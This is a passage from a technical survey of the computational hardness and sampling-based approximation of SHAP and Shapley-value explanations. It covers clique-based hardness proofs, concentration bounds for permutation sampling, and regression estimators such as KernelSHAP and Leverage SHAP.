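After copying, the score is at least 2^(mr)/(nr + 1) if the original graph has a clique of m vertices, and at most 2^(2mr/3 + n) if no clique has more than m/3 vertices, with both bounds multiplied by 2^(−(nr+1)). The second exponent contains 2mr/3 rather than mr/3 because the coalition weights can make a large clique count for much more than a small one. The gap between m and m/3 is wide enough to allow for this doubling, since 2m/3 is still less than m.

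Arenas and colleagues choose r = n². With 100 vertices and m = 30, each vertex gets 10,000 copies, and the score in the first case is more than 2^99,880 times the score in the second. An estimate with a relative error of 99 per cent would still distinguish the two cases.

The counting identity also shows why scores for monotone formulas are hard to approximate. When the explained input is all ones, no score in a monotone formula is negative, and the scores add up to the fraction of inputs that the formula rejects. If every score had a relative error of at most ε, so would their sum, which would give an equally good estimate of the number of cliques. The theorem shows that approximating the score of a single feature is already hard.

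The result also holds for ANDs of two-feature ORs in which either no feature or every feature is negated, because negating a model only changes the sign of its scores, and swapping 0 and 1 in every feature, in both the model and the input, leaves the scores unchanged. It also holds for neural networks with one hidden layer of threshold neurons, since one neuron can represent each term. For trees that decide by majority vote, the zero test rules out relative approximation even of baseline scores, because deciding whether such a score is positive is NP-hard.

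### Which of two features scores higher

Ranking features by importance is also hard, even when accurate scores aren't needed. Arenas and colleagues prove that, unless NP = RP, no randomized polynomial-time algorithm can reliably decide which of two features has the higher score, even for monotone DNF formulas with at most three features per term.

The proof compares two graphs on the same vertices using the formula (A AND x) OR (B AND y), where A and B are the graphs' two-feature formulas. Multiplying this out gives terms of three features. In the explained input, x and y are 0 and all other features are 1. For any value function v, the difference between the scores of x and y is a weighted average of v(S ∪ {x}) − v(S ∪ {y}) over coalitions S of the other features. Fixing x to 0 leaves B AND y, and fixing y to 0 leaves A AND x. The difference therefore depends on how often A and B are false,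 and y scores higher exactly when the graph of B has the larger weighted count of cliques.

Let B encode an unknown graph and let A encode a reference graph, which consists of t isolated vertices and a clique on the rest. The weighted count for a reference graph is easy to compute and shrinks as t grows. Comparing the unknown graph with the reference graphs for t = 2, 3, … therefore places its count between those of two consecutive reference graphs. These two counts differ by a factor of at most 8/3, so their midpoint estimates the unknown count with a relative error of at most 5/6. The previous theorem rules out such an estimate, so it also rules out the comparisons.

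In these instances the two scores can be large in magnitude and almost equal. If A and B accept nearly all inputs, the formula behaves like x OR y, and both features score about −3/8. Even very accurate estimates might then not show which score is higher. The theorem does not rule out finding the higher-scoring feature whenever the scores differ by at least 0.01, and sampling with an additive guarantee can do this. In most applications a smaller difference would not be worth reporting.

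### Scores too small to matter

These are worst-case results, so they do not show that the formulas people use are hard to approximate. Deterministic DNF formulas, for instance, have an exact polynomial-time algorithm. The hard formulas in the monotone proof are also very large. In the 100-vertex example, the formula has 1,000,001 features, and the score of x is below 2^(−399,900) even if the graph's largest clique has 30 vertices.

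For a loan decision, reporting a score of 10^(−11) as zero does no harm. Relative error matters more when the model's output is tiny. Suppose a model predicts that a component will fail with probability one in a million, compared with an average of one in ten million. The scores then sum to less than 10^(−6), so an additive error of 0.01 would make every score meaningless.

Tiny scores are also the only obstacle to a relative guarantee when the value function is bounded and easy to sample. The gap property holds if every non-zero score is at least g in absolute value, where 1/g is at most polynomial in the input size. Under this property, an algorithm can achieve a relative error of ε, for ε up to 1/3, by estimating the score with an additive error of at most ε · g and returning 0 if the estimate is smaller than g/2 in absolute value. If the true score is 0, the estimate is at most g/3 in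 absolute value, so the algorithm returns 0. Otherwise, the estimate is at least 2g/3 in absolute value, so the algorithm returns it, and its error is at most ε times the absolute value of the score. The number of samples grows with the inverse square of the additive error, so the running time stays polynomial and the method is an FPRAS.

### Facts in a database

Shapley values of database rows have the gap property. *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering* (Livshits et al., 2020) treats the rows of a database as players who share the credit for a query's answer. For a yes-or-no query, a coalition of rows is worth 1 if the answer is yes on those rows alone, and 0 otherwise. Rows outside the coalition are removed, so this is baseline SHAP with an all-ones input and an all-zeros reference.

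Suppose a query asks whether any approved supplier ships to any approved city. It joins three tables: approved suppliers, shipments, and approved cities. *Tractability Frontiers of the Shapley Value for Aggregate Conjunctive Queries* (Standke and Kimelfeld, 2025) recounts a result by Livshits and colleagues that covers queries of this type. If no table occurs twice, exact Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time only for hierarchical queries. A query is hierarchical if, for any two variables, the set of tables that mention one and the set that mention the other are either disjoint or nested. Here the supplier appears in the first two tables and the city in the last two. These sets overlap without being nested, so exact values are #P-hard to compute.

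These scores can be approximated because a yes answer never needs more than three rows. If a row can change the answer, it does so when it joins some set of at most two others. With n rows, a given row comes third, right after two particular rows, in a fraction 2/(n(n − 1)(n − 2)) of all orders, and smaller sets come up more often. Extra rows never turn a yes into a no, so nothing cancels this contribution. For a query that joins q tables, the same reasoning shows that every non-zero score is at least 1/n^q, which is one over a polynomial as long as the query is fixed.

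A polynomial number of samples can still be very large. A row's score is the fraction of random orders in which its arrival changes the answer. With 1,000 rows, the bound on this score for the supplier query is about 2 · 10^(−9), and estimating a fraction that small to within a relative error of 10 per cent takes on the order of 10^11 samples.

Kara and colleagues point out the contrast with SHAP scores, for which monotone DNF formulas have no FPRAS. The two kinds of score can differ greatly, as they do for the OR of 31 features on an all-ones input. With an all-zeros reference, the first feature to join changes the output from 0 to 1, so each feature scores 1/31. If fair coin flips set the features that have not yet joined, the output is almost certainly 1 before any feature joins, and each feature scores 1.5 · 10^(−11).

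The same reasoning applies to interventional SHAP when the missing features come from m rows of data. For a monotone DNF formula with at most q features per term and an all-ones input, each reference row gives a baseline score that is either 0 or at least 1/n^q. The average over the rows is therefore either 0 or at least 1/(m · n^q), so an FPRAS exists. The impossibility theorem uses the same kind of formula and the same input, but it sets the missing features by fair coin flips, which can produce 2^n different references. Arenas and colleagues left open whether conditional SHAP has an FPRAS for all DNF formulas and inputs under empirical distributions.

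### Parts of a query and weights in a ranking

The gap can disappear when the players are parts of the query, because the number of players is then no longer fixed. In *The Importance of Parameters in Database Queries*, Gilad, Grohe and colleagues (2024) consider a user who wants to know why an expected answer is missing. The players are the query's filters, and a coalition is worth 1 if its filters alone remove every row that could have produced the answer. Computing exact scores is #P-hard even for queries on a single table.

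Suppose there are 50 such rows and 100 filters. Filters 1 to 50 each remove a different row, and each of the other 50 removes all of them. Filter 1 makes a difference only if it joins after filters 2 to 50 and before all the others, so its score is 49! · 50!/100!, or about 2 · 10^(−31). If a coalition's value is instead the number of rows it removes, the filters that remove a row share the credit for it equally. Filter 1 is one of 51 filters that remove its row, so it scores 1/51. Changing how coalitions are valued can therefore restore the gap. The new scores are also easy to compute exactly for a single table.

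Gilad and colleagues mainly study the values that a user enters into a query, such as the date and the airline's country in a flight search. The worth of a coalition of these parameters is the expected similarity between the original result and the result when the coalition keeps its values and the other parameters vary at random. If the query is fixed, computing exact scores takes polynomial time under mild conditions, because there are only polynomially many combinations of values to try. When the query is part of the input, the problem can be #P-hard, and they give a sampling method with an additive guarantee.

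The method draws a random coalition, samples the remaining parameters conditional on the coalition's values, and measures the similarity. It repeats this many times with the parameter of interest in the coalition and many times without it, then takes the difference between the two averages. The parameters may depend on one another, as long as the similarity is bounded and one can sample the rest efficiently after fixing any of them. The method does not give a percentage-error guarantee. Missing parameters are random here, as they are in SHAP with fair coins, so the argument that rules out tiny scores for database facts does not apply.

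*The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions* (Standke, Tziavelis and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to column weights in a ranking, such as the weight of research output in a league table of universities. Every case it studies has a polynomial-time sampling method with an additive guarantee, but the difficulty of exact computation depends on how one measures a change in the ranking. If the measure is the number of pairs that swap places, the expected value is a sum over pairs and can be computed from the probability that one record precedes another. Computing these probabilities takes polynomial time for all the rankings considered, except weighted sums of numbers with many digits. If the measure is the largest move by any record, exact computation is #P-hard.

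How much an additive error matters also depends on the measure. With 100 records, up to 4,950 pairs can swap, so an error of 0.5 in the number of swaps is very small. For a single record's position, the same error is half a place. For whether a record stays in the top ten, the effect has size 0 or 1, so an estimate with an error of 0.5 is nearly useless.

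## Sampling with a guaranteed absolute error

A SHAP score is an average, so it can be estimated from a random sample. All the sampling methods with additive guarantees use this fact. The best-known method samples orderings of all the features. Mann and Shapley used it around 1960 to estimate voting power in the US electoral college, and Castro and colleagues proposed it for games in general in 2009, according to the survey *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022).

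### One random order at a time

For interventional SHAP, one round of permutation sampling has three steps.

1. Draw a random order of the n features.
2. Draw one input z from the background distribution D and run the model on it.
3. Go through the order, replacing each feature's value in z with its value in x. Run the model after each replacement and record the change in output as that feature's marginal contribution.

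After m rounds, a feature's estimated score is the mean of its m recorded contributions.

In the running example, x1 AND (x2 OR x3) with input (1, 1, 1), suppose the order is 2, 1, 3 and z is (0, 0, 1). The model's successive inputs are (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1), and its outputs are 0, 0, 1 and 1. Feature 1 gets a contribution of 1 and the other two get 0. In the long run, feature 1 gets a contribution of 1 in 11/24 of the rounds, and this fraction is its score.

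The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is the score φ_i. For a fixed order, the average of f(x_(P ∪ {i}); z_rest) − f(x_P; z_rest) over z is v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P), by linearity of expectation. Averaging over orders gives the permutation form of φ_i. One background draw per order is enough because no single coalition value has to be accurate.

Drawing one background per order is also the best use of a fixed number of model runs. With K backgrounds for each of m orders, the variance of the estimate is A/m + B/(mK), where A comes from the order and B from the background. The budget fixes mK, and therefore the second term, so the variance is lowest when m is as large as possible, which means K = 1.

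### Conditional SHAP needs conditional samples

A single z does not work for conditional SHAP because fixing another feature changes the distribution of the remaining ones. Each step of the order needs a new draw from D, conditioned on agreeing with x on all the features fixed so far. The changes in output are then unbiased estimates again.

For some distributions these draws are easy. With naive Bayes, one draws the parent feature given the fixed features, then each remaining feature given the parent. With the rows of a dataset that includes x, one picks a random row that matches x on the fixed features. In both cases, exact conditional scores are hard to compute, but sampling estimates them efficiently with a small additive error.

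Other distributions are easy to sample from but hard to sample from conditionally. Suppose all features but the last are fair coin flips, and the last is 1 exactly when the coins satisfy some Boolean formula. A draw conditional on the last feature being 1 gives a satisfying assignment, so a fast method for such draws would solve an NP-complete problem. In practice, people fit a model of the conditional distribution and sample from that. The guarantee then applies to scores under the fitted distribution, which may differ from those under the real one.

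### How many orders are enough

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the mean of m independent draws can be from its expected value when every draw lies in an interval of length r:

P( |estimate − φ_i| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2mε²/r²)

If the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, marginal contributions lie between −1 and 1, so r = 2 and the bound is 2 · exp(−mε²/2). The probability that at least one of n features misses by ε or more is at most n times this (the union bound). Setting 2n · exp(−mε²/2) equal to δ gives

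m = (2/ε²) · ln(2n/δ)

*Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) uses the same two steps to score training examples. Contributions computed from the same order depend on one another, but Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013) point out in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* that reusing each order for every feature does not weaken the bound. The union bound does not require independence, and Hoeffding's inequality requires it only between rounds.

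For 100 features, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln(4,000) ≈ 8.29, so m is about 166,000. Each order takes 101 model runs, which makes 16.8 million runs in total. At 10,000 runs a second, they take 28 minutes.

These numbers do not depend on the type of model. The same 166,000 orders are enough for logistic regression and for majority-vote trees, whose exact scores are #P-hard to compute. Halving the error ε quadruples m, while cutting the failure probability δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 raises m by just over half.

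### Many features, small scores

An error of 0.01 is acceptable when the scores are around 0.2, but scores tend to shrink as the number of features grows. By efficiency, they sum to at most 1 in absolute value, so if 1,000 features have similar scores, each is at most about 0.001. An error of 0.01 would be ten times the score. Reducing the error to a tenth of the score requires ε = 0.0001, for which the formula gives 2.1 billion orders, or about 2.1 trillion model runs. At 10,000 runs a second, this would take almost seven years.

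Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, calculate how fast scores shrink when the players are dataset owners who pool their data. If the value of the pooled data changes smoothly and the other owners are random draws from one population, a typical owner's score falls in proportion to log(n)/n. Going from 1,000 owners to 2,000 then shrinks the score by a factor of about 1.8, so keeping the same percentage error requires sampling about 3.3 times as many orders. *The Impact of Negation on the Complexity of the Shapley Value* (2019) constructs databases in which scores shrink exponentially.

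One remedy is to score groups of features, such as patches of an image. With 20 groups, a typical score might be 0.05. Estimating the scores to within a tenth of that takes about 535,000 orders, or 11 million model runs. The score of a group treated as a single player can differ from the sum of its members' scores, but the two are equal if the value function is a sum of separate parts, one for each group. *Shapley Values* (2025), a paper on paired sampling, proves that in this case every order gives the group totals exactly. The proof applies the cancellation behind the efficiency property to each part separately.

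### Bounds that use the variance

Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case, in which contributions fall at the two ends of their range equally often. Bachrach, Markakis and colleagues (2009), in *Approximating power indices*, tested how much the bound overstates the required sample size. They generated random weighted voting games with 10 to 13 players, computed the exact Shapley values, and ran the sampling method 10,000 times on each game. About a quarter of the prescribed sample was usually enough. In a voting game with 12 players, a player's average score is 1/12 and each contribution is 0 or 1, so the variance is about 0.08, compared with the 0.25 that Hoeffding's bound allows for.

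Maleki and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality when the variance σ² of a feature's contributions is known. It requires σ²/(δε²) orders for one feature. With n features, each estimate may fail with probability at most δ/n, so the factor 1/δ becomes n/δ. For 1,000 features with a variance of 0.001 each, at the same ε and δ as before, Chebyshev's inequality requires 2 billion orders, only slightly fewer than Hoeffding's inequality does.

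Bernstein's inequality combines a variance term with a logarithm:

m = [ (2σ² + 2bε/3) / ε² ] · ln(2n/δ)

where b is the largest possible distance of a contribution from its mean. If no contribution is negative, each lies between 0 and 1, and its variance is at most its mean. For 1,000 features with scores of 0.001, the formula gives 2.2 million orders, about a thousandth of Hoeffding's 2.1 billion. Nobody has to know the variance beforehand, since versions of the inequality that use the sample's own variance need only slightly more orders.

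Most of the saving disappears when contributions are large and cancel out. For example, a parity model outputs 1 if an odd number of its features are 1. With a coin-flip background, each feature changes the output in half of all rounds, sometimes up and sometimes down. The variance is about 1/2, while the score has an absolute value of only 1/(2n). Bernstein's inequality then only halves the number of rounds required by Hoeffding's inequality.

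In monotone supermodular games, the variance is small enough to guarantee a relative error. A player's contribution in such a game is never negative and never shrinks as the coalition grows. One example is an AND of features with an all-ones input. A player contributes most when joining last, which happens in 1/n of all orders, so no contribution exceeds n times the player's score φ. The variance is therefore at most (n − 1) · φ². In *Computing Shapley Value in Supermodular Coalitional Games*, Liben-Nowell, Sharp and colleagues conclude from this bound that sampling 4n(n − 1)/ε² orders gives every score a relative error of at most ε with probability at least 3/4. They later reported a mistake in their proof and pointed to Maleki's 2015 doctoral thesis, which correctly proves a version of the theorem. The method needs exact coalition values, because the contribution from a single background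 draw can exceed n · φ.

### Stratified and paired orders

Stratification means sampling separately from groups of similar cases. Maleki and colleagues apply it to Shapley values by grouping a player's (here, a feature's) contributions by coalition size. Each size has the same total weight in the Shapley formula, so sampling each equally often removes the variation between sizes from the estimate's error. If a feature's contribution depends only on the size of the coalition, one sample per size gives the exact score. To do this for all features at once, one can draw a single order of the n features and use all n of its rotations, which put every feature in every position exactly once.

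Another technique uses each sampled order together with its reverse. Suppose the value function is a sum of terms that each involve at most two features. If a term contributes only when features i and j are both present, all of it goes to whichever joins second. In the reverse order it goes to the other feature, so the average gives half to each, which is the correct Shapley split. One pair of orders therefore gives the exact scores, provided the coalition values are exact. For a term that contributes only when three features are all present, the pair gives half to the first, half to the last and nothing to the middle one, whereas the correct share is a third each.

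The running example has a three-way term, so pairing reduces the variance but does not eliminate it. With exact coalition values, the pair of orders 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1 gives estimates of 7/16, 1/8 and 1/16, while the true scores are 11/24, 1/12 and 1/12. Compared with two independent orders, pairing halves the variance for feature 1 and divides it by five for features 2 and 3.

Neither technique affects the variance from the background. When each order uses one coin-flip background, the order accounts for only 5/44 of the variance for feature 2 and 2/143 for feature 1. Baseline SHAP has a single reference input, so the order is the only source of randomness and both techniques have their full effect.

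### How few model runs could be enough

Canetti, Even and Goldreich (1994), in *Lower Bounds for Sampling Algorithms for Estimating the Average*, proved that estimating the average of an unknown function with values between 0 and 1 requires on the order of (1/ε²) · log(1/δ) queries. This holds even for algorithms that choose each query based on the earlier answers.

Their argument also applies to Shapley scores. Suppose the output is always 0 without feature 1. For each coalition that contains between a quarter and three quarters of the other features, a coin toss decides whether adding feature 1 raises the output to 1 (heads) or has no effect (tails). Every toss uses the same coin, which lands heads with probability either 1/2 + 2ε or 1/2 − 2ε. Adding feature 1 to any other coalition has no effect. The middle-sized coalitions carry about half of the Shapley weight, and there are exponentially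 many of them, so the score is almost exactly 1/4 + ε or 1/4 − ε. Each model run reveals at most one toss, and telling the two possible coins apart takes on the order of (1/ε²) · log(1/δ) tosses.

Permutation sampling matches this bound up to a constant factor for a single feature, which needs only two runs per order. For all n features it needs n + 1 runs per order, and other methods can do better. *Adalina* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) analyses estimators that draw random coalitions instead of orders. Each coalition's value then counts towards the score of every feature, positively for members and negatively for the rest, whereas a value computed along an order affects only two features. The paper shows that O((n/ε²) · log(1/δ)) runs keep the Euclidean length of the vector of n errors below ε.

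The variance of each feature's estimate, under their best choice of coalition sizes, stays below a constant that doesn't depend on the number of features. For the earlier case of 100 features and ε = 0.01, Bernstein's inequality then gives roughly 400,000 model runs instead of 16.8 million. But permutation sampling can need just as few runs when no contribution is negative. With 100 scores of 0.01 each, the same inequality gives about 2,200 orders, or 220,000 runs.

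All these methods need randomness. Bachrach and colleagues prove this for the Banzhaf index, which weights a player's contributions to all coalitions equally. Any deterministic algorithm needs exponentially many queries to compute the index with an error below c/√n, for some constant c. They also prove that no randomized algorithm can reach exponentially small errors with polynomially many queries.

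### Ranking features

If two scores differ by g and both estimates are within g/2 of the truth, the larger score gets the larger estimate. With ε = g/2, Hoeffding's formula becomes (8/g²) · ln(2n/δ). For 100 features, a gap of 0.01 requires about 660,000 sampled orders, and a gap of 0.001 requires 66 million. No number of sampled orders can establish that two scores are equal. Because gaps can be exponentially small, sampling doesn't avoid the worst-case hardness of comparing scores.

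Comparing just two features takes fewer model runs if we sample the difference between their scores directly. This difference is the average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}), where S is a random coalition of the other features whose size is equally likely to be anything from 0 to n − 2. In the running example, the average for features 1 and 2 is 1/2 · (3/4 − 1/2) + 1/2 · (1 − 1/2) = 3/8, which equals 11/24 − 1/12. Each sample takes two model runs with the same background. If the gap is 0.01, about 60,000 samples, or 120,000 runs, are enough to tell which feature scores higher with 95 per cent confidence. Ranking all 100 features by the first method takes about 67 million runs if the smallest gap is also 0.01.

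In practice the gap is unknown, so the ranking has to come from the intervals around the estimates. Bachrach and colleagues give each of n players an interval that fails with probability at most δ/n. If no two intervals overlap, the order of their centres is the correct ranking with probability at least 1 − δ. For SHAP scores with outputs between 0 and 1, the interval after m orders is the estimate plus or minus

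√( 2 · ln(2n/δ) / m )

With 100 features, 10,000 orders and δ = 0.05, this is 0.041. A report on a loan decision might then look like this, if all the other features have estimates below 0.01:

| Feature | Estimate | Interval | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.21 | 0.17 to 0.25 | 1 |
| Repayment history | 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.16 | 2 or 3 |
| Age | 0.10 | 0.06 to 0.14 | 2 or 3 |

The data are enough to identify these three as the top features and income as the first, but not to order the other two. If that order matters, one can sample the difference between those two features alone. Otherwise, reporting a tie is more accurate than giving a ranking that another run might reverse.

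Many people instead compute intervals from the normal distribution, as the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors. These intervals are shorter, but Maleki and colleagues point out that they are valid only in the limit of infinitely many samples. Suppose a feature contributes 1 in one of every 10,000 orders and 0 in the rest. If we sample 1,000 orders, there is a 90 per cent chance that every contribution we record is 0. The standard error is then also 0, so the interval contains only 0 and misses the true value of 1/10,000.

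Checking the intervals repeatedly and stopping as soon as they separate also weakens the guarantee, because each check adds another chance of error. A simple correction is to check after 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, ... orders and allow error probabilities of δ/2, δ/4, δ/8, ..., which sum to at most δ.

A report should give the intervals, the number of orders sampled, the value of δ, the background distribution, and whether the intervals hold for all features together or only one at a time. The intervals cover only the error from sampling orders. If the background is 100 rows from a much larger dataset, the intervals are for the scores relative to those 100 rows, and sampling more orders will not correct for unrepresentative rows.

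## Regression estimators and what they guarantee

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, estimates Shapley values by regression instead of by averaging marginal contributions. For years, no one knew how far its estimates might be from the true values after a given number of model evaluations.

### Scores as regression coefficients

Suppose we approximate the value function by an additive one, in which each feature i is worth a fixed amount x_i and a coalition is worth v(∅) plus the amounts of its members. We require the amounts to add up to v(N) − v(∅), which makes the approximation exact for the empty and the full coalition. For the remaining 2^n − 2 coalitions, we minimise the weighted squared error

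Σ over S with 0 < |S| < n of w(|S|) · [ v(∅) + Σ_{i∈S} x_i − v(S) ]²

with weights w(s) = 1 / [ C(n, s) · s · (n − s) ]. The amounts that minimise it are exactly the Shapley values, a result that Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, trace back to Charnes and colleagues in 1988.

To see why, take two features i and j. At the minimum, shifting a tiny amount from x_j to x_i leaves the error unchanged to first order. The shift affects only coalitions that contain exactly one of the two, and these come in pairs S ∪ {i} and S ∪ {j} of equal weight. Working out the condition gives

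x_i − x_j = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i, j} of n · w(|S| + 1) · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) ]

The coefficients n · w(|S| + 1) add up to 1 and give each size of S the same total weight, so the right-hand side is the average that equals the difference between the two features' Shapley scores. The regression solution therefore has the same pairwise differences as the Shapley scores. Since the constraint also gives it the same total, the solution equals the vector of Shapley scores.

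In the running example, x1 AND (x2 OR x3) with input (1, 1, 1), both coalition sizes have weight 1/6. The scores 11/24, 2/24 and 2/24 give this fit:

| Coalition | v(S) | v(∅) plus members' scores | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 18/24 | 20/24 | 2/24 |
| {2} and {3} | 12/24 | 11/24 | −1/24 |
| {1, 2} and {1, 3} | 24/24 | 22/24 | −2/24 |
| {2, 3} | 12/24 | 13/24 | 1/24 |

The weighted squared error is 1/6 · 15/576, or about 0.0043, and no other amounts with the same total do better.

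### KernelSHAP

Solving the full regression requires the value of every coalition. KernelSHAP instead samples coalitions with probability proportional to w(|S|), evaluates v on them, and fits the regression to the sample. Heavily weighted coalitions appear more often, so each draw can count equally in the fit. If v is additive, the fit is exact once the sample contains enough different coalitions to determine the amounts.

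The method originally had no guarantee for a finite sample. Its estimates converge to the true scores, and *Shapley Values*, the 2025 paper on paired sampling, shows that their error is asymptotically normal. But both results hold only in the limit, so they don't bound the error after, say, 1,000 evaluations.

The estimates are also biased in general. The regression's solution combines a matrix, which depends only on which coalitions are sampled, with a vector that also depends on their values. KernelSHAP estimates both from the same draws. In 2021, Covert and Lee proposed an unbiased variant. According to *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025), it replaces the sampled matrix with its exact expected value, which has a known formula. The variant's estimates were worse in practice, because the sampling errors in KernelSHAP's matrix and vector partly cancel. When v is additive, KernelSHAP's errors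 cancel completely, but the unbiased variant still has errors.

Musco and Witter changed KernelSHAP's sampling distribution and proved a finite-sample bound for the modified method, Leverage SHAP. *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* (Chen et al., 2025) later gave the first finite-sample bounds for KernelSHAP itself.

### Leverage scores

The leverage score of a row in a regression measures how much the fit depends on that row. For a matrix A with rows a_S, it is

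ℓ_S = a_S · (AᵀA)⁺ · a_Sᵀ

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix while ignoring directions that it maps to zero. Equivalently, ℓ_S is the largest share of the squared length of Ac that row S can account for, over all vectors c. If the score is close to 1, some change in the coefficients shows up almost nowhere except in that row, and a sample without the row would miss it.

Here the matrix has 2^n − 2 rows, too many to compute scores for one at a time, but there is a short formula. Two candidate solutions have the same total, so their difference c sums to zero. Row S contributes w(s) · (Σ_{i∈S} c_i)², where s = |S|, and Musco and Witter show that all rows together contribute (1/n) · Σ c_i². Row S's share is largest when c takes one constant value inside S and another outside it. The squared sum over S is then s(n − s)/n times Σ c_i², so the largest share is

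ℓ_S = w(s) · s · (n − s) = 1/C(n, s)

A coalition's leverage score is one over the number of coalitions of its size, so the scores for each size sum to 1. Sampling by leverage therefore means picking a size s uniformly from 1 to n − 1, then picking a random coalition of that size. The regression corrects for the changed frequencies by weighting each sampled coalition by 1/(s(n − s)).

KernelSHAP draws size s with probability proportional to 1/(s(n − s)), which favours very small and very large coalitions. The two distributions are identical with three features but differ with four or more. The last row of the table is their geometric mean, which Chen and colleagues proposed.

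| Sampling distribution | n = 4, sizes 1, 2, 3 | n = 100, size 1 | n = 100, size 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 4/11, 3/11, 4/11 | 9.8% | 0.4% |
| Leverage scores | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Geometric mean | 0.35, 0.30, 0.35 | 3.5% | 0.7% |

### What the theorem bounds

Write ‖Zx − y‖² for the weighted squared error of the amounts x in the full regression. For any ε > 0 and constant δ > 0, Musco and Witter prove that Leverage SHAP uses an expected

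m = O( n · log(n/δ) + n/(εδ) )

evaluations of v and O(mn²) additional time. It returns scores φ̃ that sum to v(N) − v(∅) and, with probability 1 − δ, satisfy

‖Zφ̃ − y‖² ≤ (1 + ε) · ‖Zφ − y‖²

where φ is the vector of true scores. An evaluation of v is one model run under baseline SHAP, but if v averages over 100 background rows, it is 100 runs. The O hides a constant, so the theorem shows how the cost grows without giving a sample size to use.

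The inequality compares how well two sets of scores fit v, which is not what a user of SHAP wants to know. Musco and Witter therefore convert it into a bound on the scores. The excess of φ̃'s regression error over the minimum R = ‖Zφ − y‖² is exactly 1/n times the squared distance between φ̃ and φ. Hence

‖φ̃ − φ‖² ≤ ε · n · R

In the running example, n · R is 0.013, so with ε = 0.1 the error vector has length at most 0.036. The bound is tight when v is nearly additive, and R = 0 means exact recovery. To express the bound relative to the scores, they define γ as n · R divided by the sum of squared deviations of the scores from their mean, and prove that ‖φ̃ − φ‖² ≤ ε · γ · ‖φ‖². In the running example, γ is 5/36. On real data with 8 to 12 features, they found median values of γ between 0.3 and 0.4.

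Some models are much worse, such as the parity model with 101 features, an all-ones input and an all-zeros reference. Every score is 1/101, but n · R is about 4.9 because no additive function fits parity. To guarantee an error vector a tenth as long as the score vector, ε must be about 2 · 10^(−5), which makes n/ε alone about five million.

A single score can be off by nearly the whole length of the error vector. Suppose one of 100 features scores 0.5, the others score 0.005 each, and ε · γ is 0.01. The error vector then has length at most 0.05, which is 10 per cent of the largest score and ten times each of the others. Even if an error of that length is spread evenly, each score is off by 0.005, which is as large as most of the scores themselves. The guarantee is therefore informative about features that dominate the explanation but gives little information about the rest.

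The theorem is also compatible with the hardness of relative approximation. Suppose v is 1 on a single coalition of ten out of 20 features and 0 on all others. Scoring every feature zero gives a relative error of 100 per cent, because the true scores are tiny but not zero. Yet the regression error of these zero scores is 1/(1 − ℓ_S) times the minimum, which is less than 0.001 per cent above it, since ℓ_S = 1/184,756. An algorithm can therefore satisfy the theorem's guarantee without ever finding that coalition.

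### Subtracting a function that is easy to score

Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, use regression differently. Shapley values are linear, so for any function f on coalitions

φ(v) = φ(f) + φ(v − f)

A surrogate is a function f that is close to v and whose scores are quick to compute exactly. With a surrogate, sampling is only needed to estimate the scores of the remainder v − f. If the samples are random coalitions instead of orders, the variance of the estimate depends on the squares of the remainder's values, so keeping f close to v makes the estimate much more accurate.

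Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* that most existing estimators work this way, even those not designed with a surrogate in mind. In large samples, each behaves like the sampling estimator with a particular f subtracted. For KernelSHAP, f is the additive function that the regression fits. The running example shows how much the choice of f matters. All three sampling distributions give its six intermediate coalitions equal probability, so the estimators below differ only in the surrogate and in pairing (evaluating each sampled coalition together with its complement).

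| Surrogate | Mean squared length of the error after T evaluations |
|---|---|
| None (unbiased KernelSHAP) | 3.22/T |
| None, paired | 0.375/T |
| The average of v | 0.208/T |
| The average of v for each coalition size | 0.115/T |
| Additive fit (KernelSHAP, Leverage SHAP) | 0.026/T |
| Additive fit, paired | 0.005/T |

The entries for the additive fit hold for large T, since the regression has to estimate the fit first. Pairing helps a great deal when there is no surrogate, because it cancels any constant in v. If the average has already been subtracted, pairing raises the error from 0.208/T to 0.375/T. Li and colleagues give the exact condition for pairing to help. After the average is subtracted, it depends mainly on whether v tends to be high on a coalition when it is high on the complement. In the running example, v tends to be low on a coalition when it is high on the complement.

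Sums of decision trees, like additive functions, have exact scores that can be computed quickly. Witter and colleagues therefore fit boosted trees to the sampled values of v and call the result Tree MSR (maximum sample reuse). A tree fits its training coalitions so closely that the remainder looks too small on them, so they split the sample into k parts and correct each surrogate only on the part it was not trained on. This makes the estimates unbiased. If the surrogate is additive and the sample is not split, no correction is needed and the method reduces to Leverage SHAP.

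For k ≥ 2, they prove that, with probability 1 − δ, k²n/(εδ) independent samples keep the squared length of the error vector below ε times a weighted sum of the surrogate's squared errors. For Shapley values, under the sampling distribution they recommend, this sum is at most ten times the average squared error. The sample size is very conservative. With 100 features, k = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it is two million. Their main experiments use k = 10 and 40 evaluations per feature, or 4,000 evaluations for 100 features.

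Liu and colleagues then choose the surrogate and the sampling distribution together. Their estimator, EASE, uses part of its evaluation budget on a pilot sample to find where a first surrogate fits badly, then draws the remaining coalitions from a distribution that accounts for those errors. They also prove that the large-sample formula for the error is accurate for representative estimators once the number of evaluations reaches n times a power of log n. In their experiments, EASE has a lower mean squared error than existing estimators with the same budget.

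### Adalina and linear memory

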